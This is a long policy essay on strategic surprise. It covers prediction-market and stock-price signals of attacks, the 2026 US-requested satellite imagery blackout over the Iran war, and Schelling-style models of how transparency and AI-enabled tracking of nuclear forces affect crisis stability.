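Raising a price would be cheap. Bets of $164,292 accompanied the sharp jumps of June 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) describes the biggest contract before Khamenei's death as a market of mostly small bettors. To make its enemy expect an attack on the wrong day, a state could open half a dozen new accounts and buy Yes for that day. This would look just like a leak to an investigator, and traders who copy suspected insiders would push the price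 up further at their own expense. The state would lose its stake when the day passed, but a few hundred thousand dollars is very little for a deception. Repeating it would cost more but might work better, because an enemy who had seen four false spikes would probably ignore the fifth.

Holding a price down is harder. The attacker would have to keep selling Yes shares to everyone who wanted them, including its own leaking officers, and pay a dollar for each one when the attack came. If it sold them at 10 cents, it would lose 90 cents a share.

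The studies do not identify any state that has done either. Because the accounts are anonymous, it would be hard to tell a deliberately misleading bet from an honest one that lost, and Sethi notes that the lack of identity checks makes it easier to place fake orders or to trade with oneself. A government that finds suspicious bets can reasonably take minor precautions, but it would be unwise to lower its guard because the bets suggest an attack will not come until next week.

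### Oil, currencies and shares

Prices on ordinary exchanges react to war too, but so many other things move them that a leak is hard to pick out. In 2003 the economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used contracts on the removal of Saddam Hussein to estimate how the prospect of war affected oil prices. When the probability of war rose by ten percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel. With oil at around $30, that was roughly 3%, not far outside an ordinary day's movement.

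The large moves mostly follow public news. Brent crude rose by about 4% on 11 June 2025, when Washington began to withdraw embassy staff from Baghdad, and by another 7% on 13 June, after Israel had attacked. Moscow's main share index lost a third of its value on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, although pictures of the troops had been public for four months. Fan and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Chadefaux, who found that bond investors had also tended to underestimate the risk of war and were surprised when it broke out.

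Ordinary exchanges also close at weekends, while Polymarket trades at all hours. The Hamas attack of October 2023, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian bombers, the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, the capture of Maduro and the strike on Tehran all took place on a Saturday or Sunday. Someone who learned of one of these plans on Friday night could not have sold shares or bought oil futures in London or New York before the attack.

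The best-known claim of a leak in share prices concerns 7 October. Joshua Mitts, who later studied Polymarket with Ofir, and Robert Jackson, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, published *Trading on Terror?* in December 2023. They reported that short selling, a bet that a price will fall, jumped on 2 October in an American fund that holds Israeli shares. They also reported that traders in Tel Aviv sold another 4.43 million Bank Leumi shares short between 14 September and 5 October, and put the profit at 3.2 billion shekels.

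The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange rejected the paper's conclusions, pointing out that it quotes prices in agorot, hundredths of a shekel, so the profit was about 32 million shekels, not 3.2 billion. The fund's figures are ambiguous because dealers often sell short briefly to fill a customer's buy order, so a burst of short selling can come from someone who expects the price to rise. Jackson and Mitts found a similar burst in early April 2023, when Hamas had reportedly considered attacking. If that burst reflected inside knowledge, an Israeli official who acted on it would have expected the attack six months too early.

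An earlier case shows that such evidence can badly mislead. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, traders bought unusual numbers of options that would pay if United Airlines shares fell. The 9/11 Commission found that a single investment institution with no conceivable link to al-Qaeda made 95% of the purchases on 6 September, and that the institution was also buying shares in American Airlines.

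The "Pentagon pizza" indicator has the same weakness. It goes back at least to 1990, when a Domino's franchise owner in Washington said that the CIA had ordered a record 21 pizzas on the night before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Suppose that late orders surge on 90% of the nights when the United States attacks someone and on 5% of other nights. With five attacks a year, there would be about 18 false surges and four or five real ones, and no surge would show which country was the target. Anyone could also create a surge by ordering pizza.

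## Who supplies satellite images and who can withhold them

Satellite images come from a small group of companies that can stop selling them, whereas anyone can check a betting price. Believers in transparency and sceptics disagree about whether the supply of images would last through a war. The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested the supply within a week.

### The few companies that matter

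Spotting a military build-up requires sharp and frequent images, which few suppliers offer. American companies such as Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar) have long supplied much of the commercial satellite imagery of war zones, as Jassem (2026) notes in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*.

| Supplier | Based in | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | United States | Most of the world's land once a day, mostly at about three metres |
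| Vantor | United States | Fewer places, at about 30 centimetres |
| Airbus | France | High-resolution images for a few hundred dollars each |
| ICEYE | Finland | Radar images, as fine as 11 centimetres from its newest design |
| Copernicus | European Union | Free images, at ten metres or coarser |
| Chang Guang | China | More than 150 satellites |

The ICEYE figure comes from Jewett (2026), in *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*.

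Copernicus is the easiest substitute for the American companies, but it is a poor one for watching armed forces. Its pixels are ten metres wide, so an F-16 covers one or two and a large refuelling tanker about four. Christoph Koettl, who investigates images for the New York Times, told Murphy in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* that he could not make out vehicles in such pictures.

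### What Washington can order and what it can ask

The US government can order American satellite operators to stop collecting or distributing images, a power known as shutter control, because they all need its licences. According to Columbia Journalism Review, such an order is largely protected from a free-speech challenge in court because it goes to a company and not to a newspaper. The government has never formally used this power. In 2001 it instead bought up the images of Afghanistan, paying more than $1.9 million for the first of them, and KeepTrack reports that an executive of the company that sold them called this "a wonderful business transaction".

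A 2020 update to the rules narrowed shutter control, partly because foreign satellites could produce much of the same data. An order restricting images must now cover the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, but the government can still ask companies to withhold as much as it likes, and they may find it hard to refuse. Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for First Quarter of Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives revenue of $94 million for the three months to 30 April. Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026) attributes $17 million to commercial customers and $16 million to civil government, which leaves about $61 million, or nearly two-thirds, from defence and intelligence customers in several countries. Bill Greer, who worked at Maxar and co-founded the nonprofit satellite project Common Space, told Murphy that when the largest customer is also the regulator,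 "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin".

A government that buys images for its allies can stop sharing them. In March 2025, after President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, the United States suspended Ukrainian accounts on the platform it used to share commercial images it had bought. It resumed intelligence sharing within about a week, after talks in Saudi Arabia. Ukraine had other sources, including an ICEYE radar satellite whose use a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022, but it could not control how long the suspension lasted. Vantor later saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

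### The blackout of 2026

On 2 March 2026 CNN published images of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. Planet's restrictions began four days later and grew in three steps:

1. **6 March.** Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. According to an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2026), it cited the safety of people on the ground and did not say whether Washington had asked for the delay. Images of Iran were exempt, so customers could see damage in Iran at once and damage to American bases in the Gulf only after four days.
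2. **9 March.** Planet told customers that the delay would be 14 days and would now include Iran and nearby allied bases. The date is that of the customer note quoted in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. Other outlets reported the change a day or two later.
3. **4 April.** Planet made the hold indefinite and applied it to everything taken since 9 March. Its email to customers said that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same, according to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

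Under the 14-day rule, images taken up to 21 March should have been released by 4 April, so the last step withdrew almost two weeks of images that customers had only just gained access to. Planet promised exceptions under managed access for urgent needs or in the public interest, according to the message quoted in AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026).

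Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing rules, which can limit who may order or buy images of places where American and allied forces are operating or under attack. The claim that it was not contacted is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that Washington had asked every provider, though officials may have seen no need to ask a company that had already restricted access.

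Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said in June that the policy had been misunderstood. He said its "core customers" could still get images of the region straight away, and the hold applied to publication. If so, governments that paid for the service could still see the war zone, and those who lost access were mainly journalists, researchers and charities.

Planet has since lifted part of the hold. In early July it reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, which showed damage at almost 800 Iranian military sites, according to Kener's Russian-language *250,000 Images Show the Scale of Destruction in Iran* (2026). But Apollo Mapping, which resells both Vantor and Airbus images, told clients in October that for six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images of parts of the Middle East and even some places in Europe and North America, though the closed areas had recently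 shrunk a good deal (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). At the end of November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described Planet's service in the region as only partly restored.

### What the public stopped seeing

On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Trump denied the United States was responsible. News organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) adds that an American military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion.

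Much of that work used images from before the delays began. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even Planet's first delay, 96 hours, was longer than that.

Reporters who use Planet's images also said they would have written stories about weapons and the positions of forces if they had kept their access. The loss of these stories affects surprise most directly, because they are the ones that might reveal a new build-up.

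Iran's internet blackout had already limited photographs from the ground, Michigan Public (2026) reports, so investigators lost two kinds of evidence they normally check against each other. Amir Farhand, who runs the Australian image platform Soar, told Murphy he had seen a "massive spike" in fake satellite images during the war. Fake images spread more easily when nobody can buy a real one of the same place on the same day.

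Investigators found substitutes, including satellite images that Iran published of damage it had done to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post located 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against European satellite images. The Post counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. In older Planet images, it also found ten damaged structures that did not appear in Iran's. The reporting was good, but it appeared in May and depended on what one of the combatants had chosen to release.

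### Suppliers Washington cannot reach

China had more than 640 commercial satellites observing the Earth by this spring, according to Chinese state media cited in a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried. The largest group, Jilin-1, belongs to Chang Guang. State media say it can observe any place up to 40 times a day, or once every 36 minutes if evenly spaced. A second Chinese operator, in Zhuhai, is building towards more than eight observations a day, or one every three hours or less. At that rate, a satellite would pass during the three-hour missile loading in the earlier example. These claims are the operators' own, and cameras that need daylight can't work for much of the day, but the trend towards more frequent observation is clear enough.

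Foreign distributors sell some of these images too. One, Xrtech in Dubai, says it partners with a state-owned Chinese operator and advertises its service as free of "export license delays". Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images of certain places, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered their own.

Iran also had help from governments, and American licences cover none of it. Several outlets reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China, and the Financial Times found that a Chinese company had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported Russian help again in September.

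Merchant ships' position signals are even harder to withhold, because the ships broadcast them. International rules require large merchant ships to carry AIS transmitters. Crews in the Red Sea knew that the Houthis were using AIS to choose targets, and in early 2024 some entered messages such as "all Chinese crew" in the signal's destination field, hoping the Houthis would leave them alone. The signal doesn't include a ship's owner, so anyone choosing targets by nationality needs a second source, which may be out of date. In March 2024 the Houthis fired missiles at the Huang Pu, a Chinese-owned tanker that older records linked to Britain. Washington has also accused Chang Guang of helping the Houthis, which the company denies. Public signals may be enough to attack a slow tanker on a known route, but attacking a warship that has stopped transmitting requires fresh images or radar.

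### Did open images help Iran aim?

MizarVision kept publishing labelled images of American forces after the war began, without disclosing where they came from. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, wrote to the defence secretary in the spring that the company might have used images from Airbus as well as from Chinese operators. Airbus said the letter contained "many inaccuracies". The source matters because the United States can press a European company to check its resellers but has little leverage over a Chinese one beyond sanctions.

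The May sanctions covered MizarVision and two other Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. The Pentagon had said in December that Chinese commercial satellite companies had taken part in business exchanges with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but did not elaborate. The Journal could not establish whether or how Iran used Chinese images in its operations. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American supplier, which the restrictions were meant to prevent.

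The Post's count of damage gives a little indirect evidence. About 95% of the items on it were structures, which don't move, so Iran could have taken the coordinates of a hangar or a fixed radar from pictures several years old, without a fresh post from Hangzhou. The figure somewhat overstates the share of structures, because a damaged building stays visible from orbit long after crews have towed away a wrecked aircraft. Strikes on aircraft or mobile launchers that had arrived only days earlier would be better evidence that Iran used the Hangzhou posts, but even then the coordinates could have come from Russia or a spy.

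Opinions differ on how much outside help Iran needed. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Murphy that Iran's own satellites were limited and that Western commercial images would be "enormously valuable" to it for aiming and for checking results. Evan Hill, one of the Post's reporters, thought more highly of Iran's targeting after seeing the Iranian images. If Iran already had access to good images, MizarVision's posts probably added little apart from the labels, which could save an analyst some time. The posts would be more useful to a militia that had no satellites and no government willing to share images with it.

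### Protecting troops and checking claims

Some restriction is easy to defend, because a picture of aircraft parked in the open can get people killed if it is delivered within hours. Delay removes most of this danger, since a ship sailing at 30 knots can be more than 5,000 kilometres away after 96 hours, and an aircraft can leave in minutes. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, welcomed Planet's openness about its policy but thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem.

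Lair's argument leaves out the value of images for assessing damage. An enemy who learns that a radar survived will fire at it again, and a two-week-old picture may still show that it survived. Only a longer hold on images denies the enemy that information, which is probably the best reason for an indefinite hold. In this war, though, Iran had its own pictures of the damage and published more than a hundred of them.

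The safety of American troops also doesn't easily explain the area the hold covered. According to Militarnyi's account of a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Oxfam had used satellite images in Gaza to see which water systems still worked, because its staff could not reach them. Lair guessed that embarrassment over what the images had revealed led to the indefinite hold, and Greer also doubted that it was only meant to protect troops. Neither can prove a motive. A government would have made the same request whether it wanted to protect its forces or avoid scrutiny, and because it was only a request, nobody had to show that the area was the smallest necessary.

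Critics of the hold also say it will drive customers to foreign rivals. Some of Planet's competitors have cited it as an advantage for themselves, and at least one prospective customer has raised it as a concern. Planet's accounts don't show much harm so far. Revenue in the quarter to April was 42% higher than a year earlier, and the backlog of orders had grown by 72%. News organisations were never a large part of its income. Governments are buying their own satellites instead of relying on subscriptions, and some are buying from Planet, which launched the first of several for the Swedish armed forces in May. American companies may therefore keep much of the money while Washington loses some of its control over who sees the images.

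The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reports in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that experts warn the restrictions could favour Chinese companies without achieving their security purpose.

### Who is easiest to see

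An army is easier to watch when it has no influence over the companies that sell satellite images. In February 2022 the press could print Maxar's images of Russian units leaving their camp at Soloti because Moscow could not stop the company. Maxar, now called Vantor, says it has never given news outlets images of American, NATO or allied forces or their deployments, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. The public would therefore have had sharper pictures of a Russian buildup than of an identical American one on the same day.

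The restrictions began a week after the attack of 28 February, too late to hide the build-up. A government that had learned from this might ask suppliers to withhold images earlier next time. A sudden blackout might give an attack away, but if a second strike force had gathered in the Gulf in May, the lack of images would not have revealed it, because they had been unavailable since March.

Ukraine may have had a similar advantage on a smaller scale. In May 2024, three months before it attacked Kursk, it announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory. Nobody has shown that the agreement helped hide the troops, and their cover story may have been enough. But Russia had no comparable agreement with Western suppliers for images of its own side of the border.

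Harrison expects requests like the one to Planet to become more common and less effective as more countries launch satellites. That is probably right for Iran, which has Chinese and Russian suppliers. A poorer country without such suppliers would depend on whatever the companies still published, and could lose access to images of a stronger neighbour while images of its own bases remained on sale.

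Owning satellites only partly frees a country from foreign control over its images. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and the United States can't switch them off. But the Emirates made them in partnership with ICEYE, which works under European export rules. According to Kelevitch, by July the European system had already delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. He argues that the Gulf states have mostly exchanged dependence on American companies for dependence on Finnish, Chinese or Turkish ones.

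## Two views of what transparency does to crisis stability

A government that asks satellite companies to withhold images usually fears that an enemy will use them to aim weapons. In some crises it would do better to let the enemy look, because an enemy that wrongly expects an attack may strike first. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) illustrates the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

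Writers disagree about whether open sources make this kind of mistake more or less likely.

### A model of striking out of fear

Suppose a government must decide this week whether to strike or wait. It puts a value between 0 and 1 on each outcome: P for peace, F for striking first and S for being struck first. It also estimates the probability, q, that the other side is about to strike.

Striking is worth F. Waiting is worth P if no attack comes and S if one does, or (1 − q)P + qS on average. Comparing the two shows that striking pays when:

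q > (P − F) ÷ (P − S)

The numerator is what the government loses by attacking an enemy that would not have attacked. The denominator is what it loses if it waits and the enemy attacks. With P = 0.6, F = 0.4 and S = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.40. This government prefers peace to any war, but it will start one if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40%.

| Situation | P | F | S | Strike if q exceeds |
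|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Better warning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Better tracking of the enemy's weapons | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

Better warning gives the target time to scatter its aircraft and alert its air defences. A first strike then achieves less, and a government that waits suffers less if the enemy attacks, so it can wait until it is almost certain of an attack before striking first. Better tracking lets whoever strikes first destroy more of the other side's weapons. In this example, which uses invented values, a 9% suspicion of an attack is then enough to start a war. When both improve, the level of suspicion needed to strike first hardly changes. Two people can therefore agree that sensors have improved enormously but disagree about whether this makes crises more stable.

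The alarm system described earlier shows how easily q can cross these thresholds. It catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. In ordinary times, an alarm raises the chance of attack from 0.5% to 8%, which is below all four thresholds but only just below the one for better tracking. In a crisis where the chance is already 10%, an alarm raises it to 67%. A government at the starting point would then strike, while one with better warning would still wait. A government with better tracking would already have struck at 10%, before the alarm.

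### Fear that feeds on itself

In a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling first examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could turn a small risk of attack into a large one. He called this a "multiplier" effect. He found no multiplier for two calculating governments that both know how likely the other is to attack irrationally, because the risk either stays the same or becomes a certainty. In his main example, a 20% chance of irrational attack on each side leaves the risk unchanged. If one side's chance is 80%, both attack at once, because the steadier government strikes in self-defence and the other knows it will.

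The multiplier appears when fear changes the likelihood of an attack without anyone deciding to attack. Nervous people may do this, and so may a warning system when its operators start accepting weaker evidence. A simplified version of Schelling's idea puts the chance that each side attacks at a basic risk, a, plus a fraction, m, of the chance that the other side attacks. If the two sides are alike, then:

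q = a ÷ (1 − m)

With a basic risk of 5% and m = 0.5, each side's chance of attacking is 10%. With m = 0.9, it is 50%, which is above the starting threshold of 0.40. The increase comes entirely from each side reacting more strongly to the other, with no change in either side's intentions.

### What the model leaves out

The model allows only two choices, but a real government can also raise its alert level, disperse its forces, call the enemy or fire a small warning shot. The model also assigns a first strike the same value whether or not the enemy is launching at that moment. Catching bombers on the ground is worth more than meeting them in the air, and Schelling's fuller formula accounts for this difference.

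A more serious limit is that the model covers only wars that neither side wants. If F is greater than P, the government attacks even when q is zero. That probably describes the Russian leadership in February 2022 and the American and Israeli leaders in February 2026, who had little fear of being invaded. Reassurance would not stop such an attacker, but warning can still help if it reduces the gain from attacking until F drops below P.

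The model also treats the value of peace, P, as fixed, although it can change a good deal during a crisis. A government that expects to lose its alliance or its oil revenue if nothing happens will put a lower value on peace. If P falls from 0.6 to 0.5 at the starting point, the threshold drops from 0.40 to 0.25, with no change in anyone's weapons or sensors. P may also differ between a country and its president, who makes the decision and may lose office if he backs down.

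Finally, the model covers a single week. A government with a 5% weekly false-alarm rate has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-week crisis.

### How transparency could make crises safer

Warning reduces the gain from striking first, so Schelling argued that a government that does not intend to attack may benefit from paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared two hostile governments to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on the company vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Cheap satellite images already have a similar effect, since a country with no satellites of its own can now buy some of the warning that only superpowers used to have.

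Schelling himself supplied the best reply. Warning helps only if the government can do something useful with it, and most of the useful measures can't be sustained for long. Aircraft can stay in the air for hours, and crews can stay on 24-hour duty for days. An enemy that sees the alert may wait for the fuel to run out, and the government on alert, knowing this, may feel that it has to attack before its aircraft land. Schelling proposed using those few days to negotiate limits on both sides' forces, with the proposals and the means of checking them worked out in advance. The objection applies mainly to countries whose forces are safe only on alert.

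Shared pictures might also calm unfounded fears. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and Moscow refused. Schelling thought the great novelty of the proposal was that a government would want its enemy to see its forces, because a government planning no attack has an interest in "assuring him through his own eyes". The idea returned in the Open Skies Treaty, which was signed in 1992, took effect in 2002 and was eventually joined by 34 countries. It allowed each member to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over the others and gave every member access to the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

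A quiet week from the same alarm system can be reassuring. If the chance of attack is 10% and the system stays silent, the chance drops to about 1.2%, well below even the 9% threshold. In such a crisis, the system would stay silent about 86% of the time.

The objection is that pictures do not show what commanders intend. By 1960 Schelling considered it obsolete to look for signs of attack in photographs of troop concentrations, because missiles could be readied so quickly. He thought an inspection system would have to report suspicious activity within hours, and eventually minutes, without too many false alarms, and he saw no assurance that anyone could build one. He was writing about nuclear missiles, and his conclusion is too pessimistic for a tank army, which still takes weeks to assemble.

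Schelling also distinguished between a system for catching the guilty and one that lets the innocent prove their innocence. A guilty government hides things, so inspectors have to search everywhere and can never be sure they have finished. An innocent government in a crisis will cooperate, and can move its bombers to a distant airfield or parade them in front of the enemy's radar. Commercial images suit this purpose fairly well because they come from a company that neither government owns, and thousands of people can check them. They would be most useful in the weeks when companies are under the most pressure to withhold them. Planet's blackout in 2026 removed images that might have reassured a government as well as images that might have helped with targeting.

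Another argument that transparency makes crises safer concerns attackers who are not acting out of fear. In 2020 Thomas Mahnken and two colleagues at an American think tank proposed "deterrence by detection". They argued that a government is less likely to try opportunistic aggression, such as seizing an island before anyone reacts, if it knows that others are watching constantly and can publish what they see. In the model, this lowers F. One objection is that detection deters only if the attacker expects serious consequences. A government that expects nothing worse than critical newspaper articles has no reason to stop, and one that wants to look threatening may enjoy the attention.

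Exposure may also undermine pretexts for war. An attacker who plans to blame the victim needs people to believe a story about a shelled village or a border raid, and such stories are harder to sustain when outsiders can check the time and place of each video. But many pretexts are meant for the attacker's own citizens, who may never see the corrections, and an attacker can go ahead without a convincing one, as Russia did in 2022. Exposing a pretext probably matters more after the attack, because other governments can agree more easily on sanctions or weapons deliveries when they don't have to argue about who started the war.

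### Finding nuclear weapons

The most serious argument that transparency makes crises more dangerous concerns a counterforce strike, an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons. A nuclear power is safe from such a strike if enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. To help them survive, it can harden its weapons in concrete silos, hide them, or build a great many.

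The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making both hardening and hiding less effective. Their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. Hardened silos no longer give much protection, so countries depend more on hiding, just as radar satellites, drones and faster data processing make hiding harder. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, warns that sensors, AI and precise weapons may together put mobile forces at risk and create incentives to strike first.

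Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They think an ability to destroy an enemy's weapons could deter some wars, and they do not recommend that the United States give it up. They doubt that restraint would achieve much, because ordinary warfare requires the same sensors.

Schelling showed why a larger arsenal is harder to disarm. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, over 800 against a force of 400, and over 2,400 against a force of 800. If the chance of destruction rises to 90%, an attacker needs only about 780 missiles against the force of 800. This is why Lieber and Press think further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilising. But the calculation assumes that the attacker knows where every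 missile is, and most of the criticism concerns that assumption.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that an attacker must find all of an opponent's nuclear forces at the same moment. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers, it would miss five on average and have about a 0.6% chance of finding all 100, so a detector that would be excellent for almost any other purpose would fall far short. The chance of finding them all rises to 37% at 99% per launcher and 90% at 99.9%.

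The hiders will also respond. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, false sensor data and loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. In a letter to an American Physical Society newsletter, critics complain that Lieber and Press never compare hiders' progress with seekers' progress, and so cannot show that seekers will gain the edge. That is a fair criticism of a prediction, but it is less reassuring about brief periods when seekers are ahead. There has been at least one such period. Winter-Levy notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

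AI could also produce such a period. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. In response, Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably want to know how anyone had tested it. No test short of war could show that the system works, and a president who ordered a strike that missed one submarine could lose several cities.

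A weak country may still panic, because it cannot be sure that the strong one has these doubts. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), nuclear powers that fear for their arsenals will move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. The fear can arise even if the tracking doesn't work. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that beliefs about technical progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks that countries take with AI and nuclear weapons. A company that boasts of tracking everything, as Jing'an did, could therefore do some harm without tracking much.

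For now, open sources probably add little to this danger. A launcher that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres an hour after a satellite photographs it, and commercial satellites usually return much later than that. Software is also poor at identifying vehicles in unfamiliar landscapes, as Shaya's radar tests showed. Governments with their own satellites, drones and intercepted signals are far better placed to hunt launchers. A build-up of tanks stays visible for weeks, so slow and imperfect public sources help much more with warning of an attack than with tracking launchers. On this evidence, open sources should raise the threshold.

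Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that mobile launchers spend most of peacetime in their garrisons. Tracking them matters only after warning has led the owner to send them out. A garrison is easy to photograph, so the world may see within a day that the launchers have gone. The owner moved them to keep them safe, but an enemy could reasonably take the empty sheds for the start of an attack. Better warning would then both protect the launchers and raise the enemy's q.

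### Attackers in a hurry

An attacker who expects others to see its preparations may shorten them. Garnier and Néron-Bancel, who recommend the "rushed attack" to commanders, also warn that easier access to information increases the temptation to strike pre-emptively. A government that would have spent two months assembling an army, leaving time for second thoughts and mediation, might instead decide within a few days.

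A government that expects its preparations for a large attack to be seen might choose a smaller attack instead of peace. Suppose that peace is worth 0.6 to the government, and that a large attack is worth 0.8 if it achieves surprise and 0.2 if the enemy sees it coming. A sudden strike on a leader or an air base is worth 0.65 however closely the enemy watches, because nobody would notice the preparations. If the enemy has a 10% chance of spotting the large attack, that attack is worth 0.74, and the government chooses it. If the chance is 50%, the large attack is worth 0.5, and the government chooses the sudden strike. Greater transparency has then prevented the large attack but led to a smaller one. If the sudden strike were worth only 0.55, the same increase in transparency would have led the government to choose peace.

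A raid is better than an invasion if the fighting ends there, because it kills fewer people and seldom lets the attacker keep territory. This argument is weaker between nuclear powers, because a sudden strike on an air base or command post might look, for the first few minutes, like the start of a much larger attack.

### Crises in public

Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos, political scientists whose *Foreign Affairs* article on satellites in Ukraine is excerpted on the CNAS website, point out that commercial images can expose the sensitive activities of the United States and its friends as well as those of its enemies. In a crisis, this publicity could make it harder for leaders to back down. Two governments that learn of a dangerous incident through secret channels can agree to ignore it, but once pictures of it are public, a leader who lets it pass looks weak. In the model, this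 lowers the value of peace to the leader. In the earlier example, a drop in that value from 0.6 to 0.5 lowered the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25.

The best reply comes from Schelling's work on threats. A threat is more believable if the person making it would suffer for not carrying it out. A leader who could not back down without humiliation may therefore persuade the other side to back down first, and the crisis may end sooner. This works if only one leader has a public to fear. If both do, each may be waiting for a retreat that would humiliate the other. Publicity can also make compromise easier, for example when a leader can point to pictures of the enemy's tanks leaving and say that he is only doing the same.

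### False alarms

Schelling's warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. As with image detectors, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more frightened will tell its operators to accept weaker evidence of an attack. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives the other government a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

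He drew the odd conclusion from this that the two sides would do best to agree to have no warning system at all if they are equally likely to attack deliberately, have to use identical systems, and value peace above a successful surprise attack. There would then be no false alarms, and each side might even be able to check that the other had no system. An agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be harder to enforce, because neither side can easily observe how much evidence the other's officers demand before they react.

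Open sources let many more people mistake a seagull for an aircraft, but they also let more people correct the mistake. A radar operator in 1960 had one screen and a few minutes to judge what it showed, whereas dozens of analysts may check the location and date of an alarming video today. Their corrections take hours and sometimes days, which is fast enough if the fear is an invasion next week but too slow to help if missiles are thought to be in the air already. Governments with good sensors of their own can ignore a public false alarm, but a government without them may, as its neighbours know, have little else to go on.

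### Information that reassures and information that helps aim

A government can rarely show an enemy that it is harmless without also revealing something the enemy can use. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) bases its theory on this difficulty. Any agreement to limit weapons must let each side see enough to be confident that the other isn't cheating, but not so much that attacking becomes attractive. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the governments reach no agreement, even if both would gain from one.

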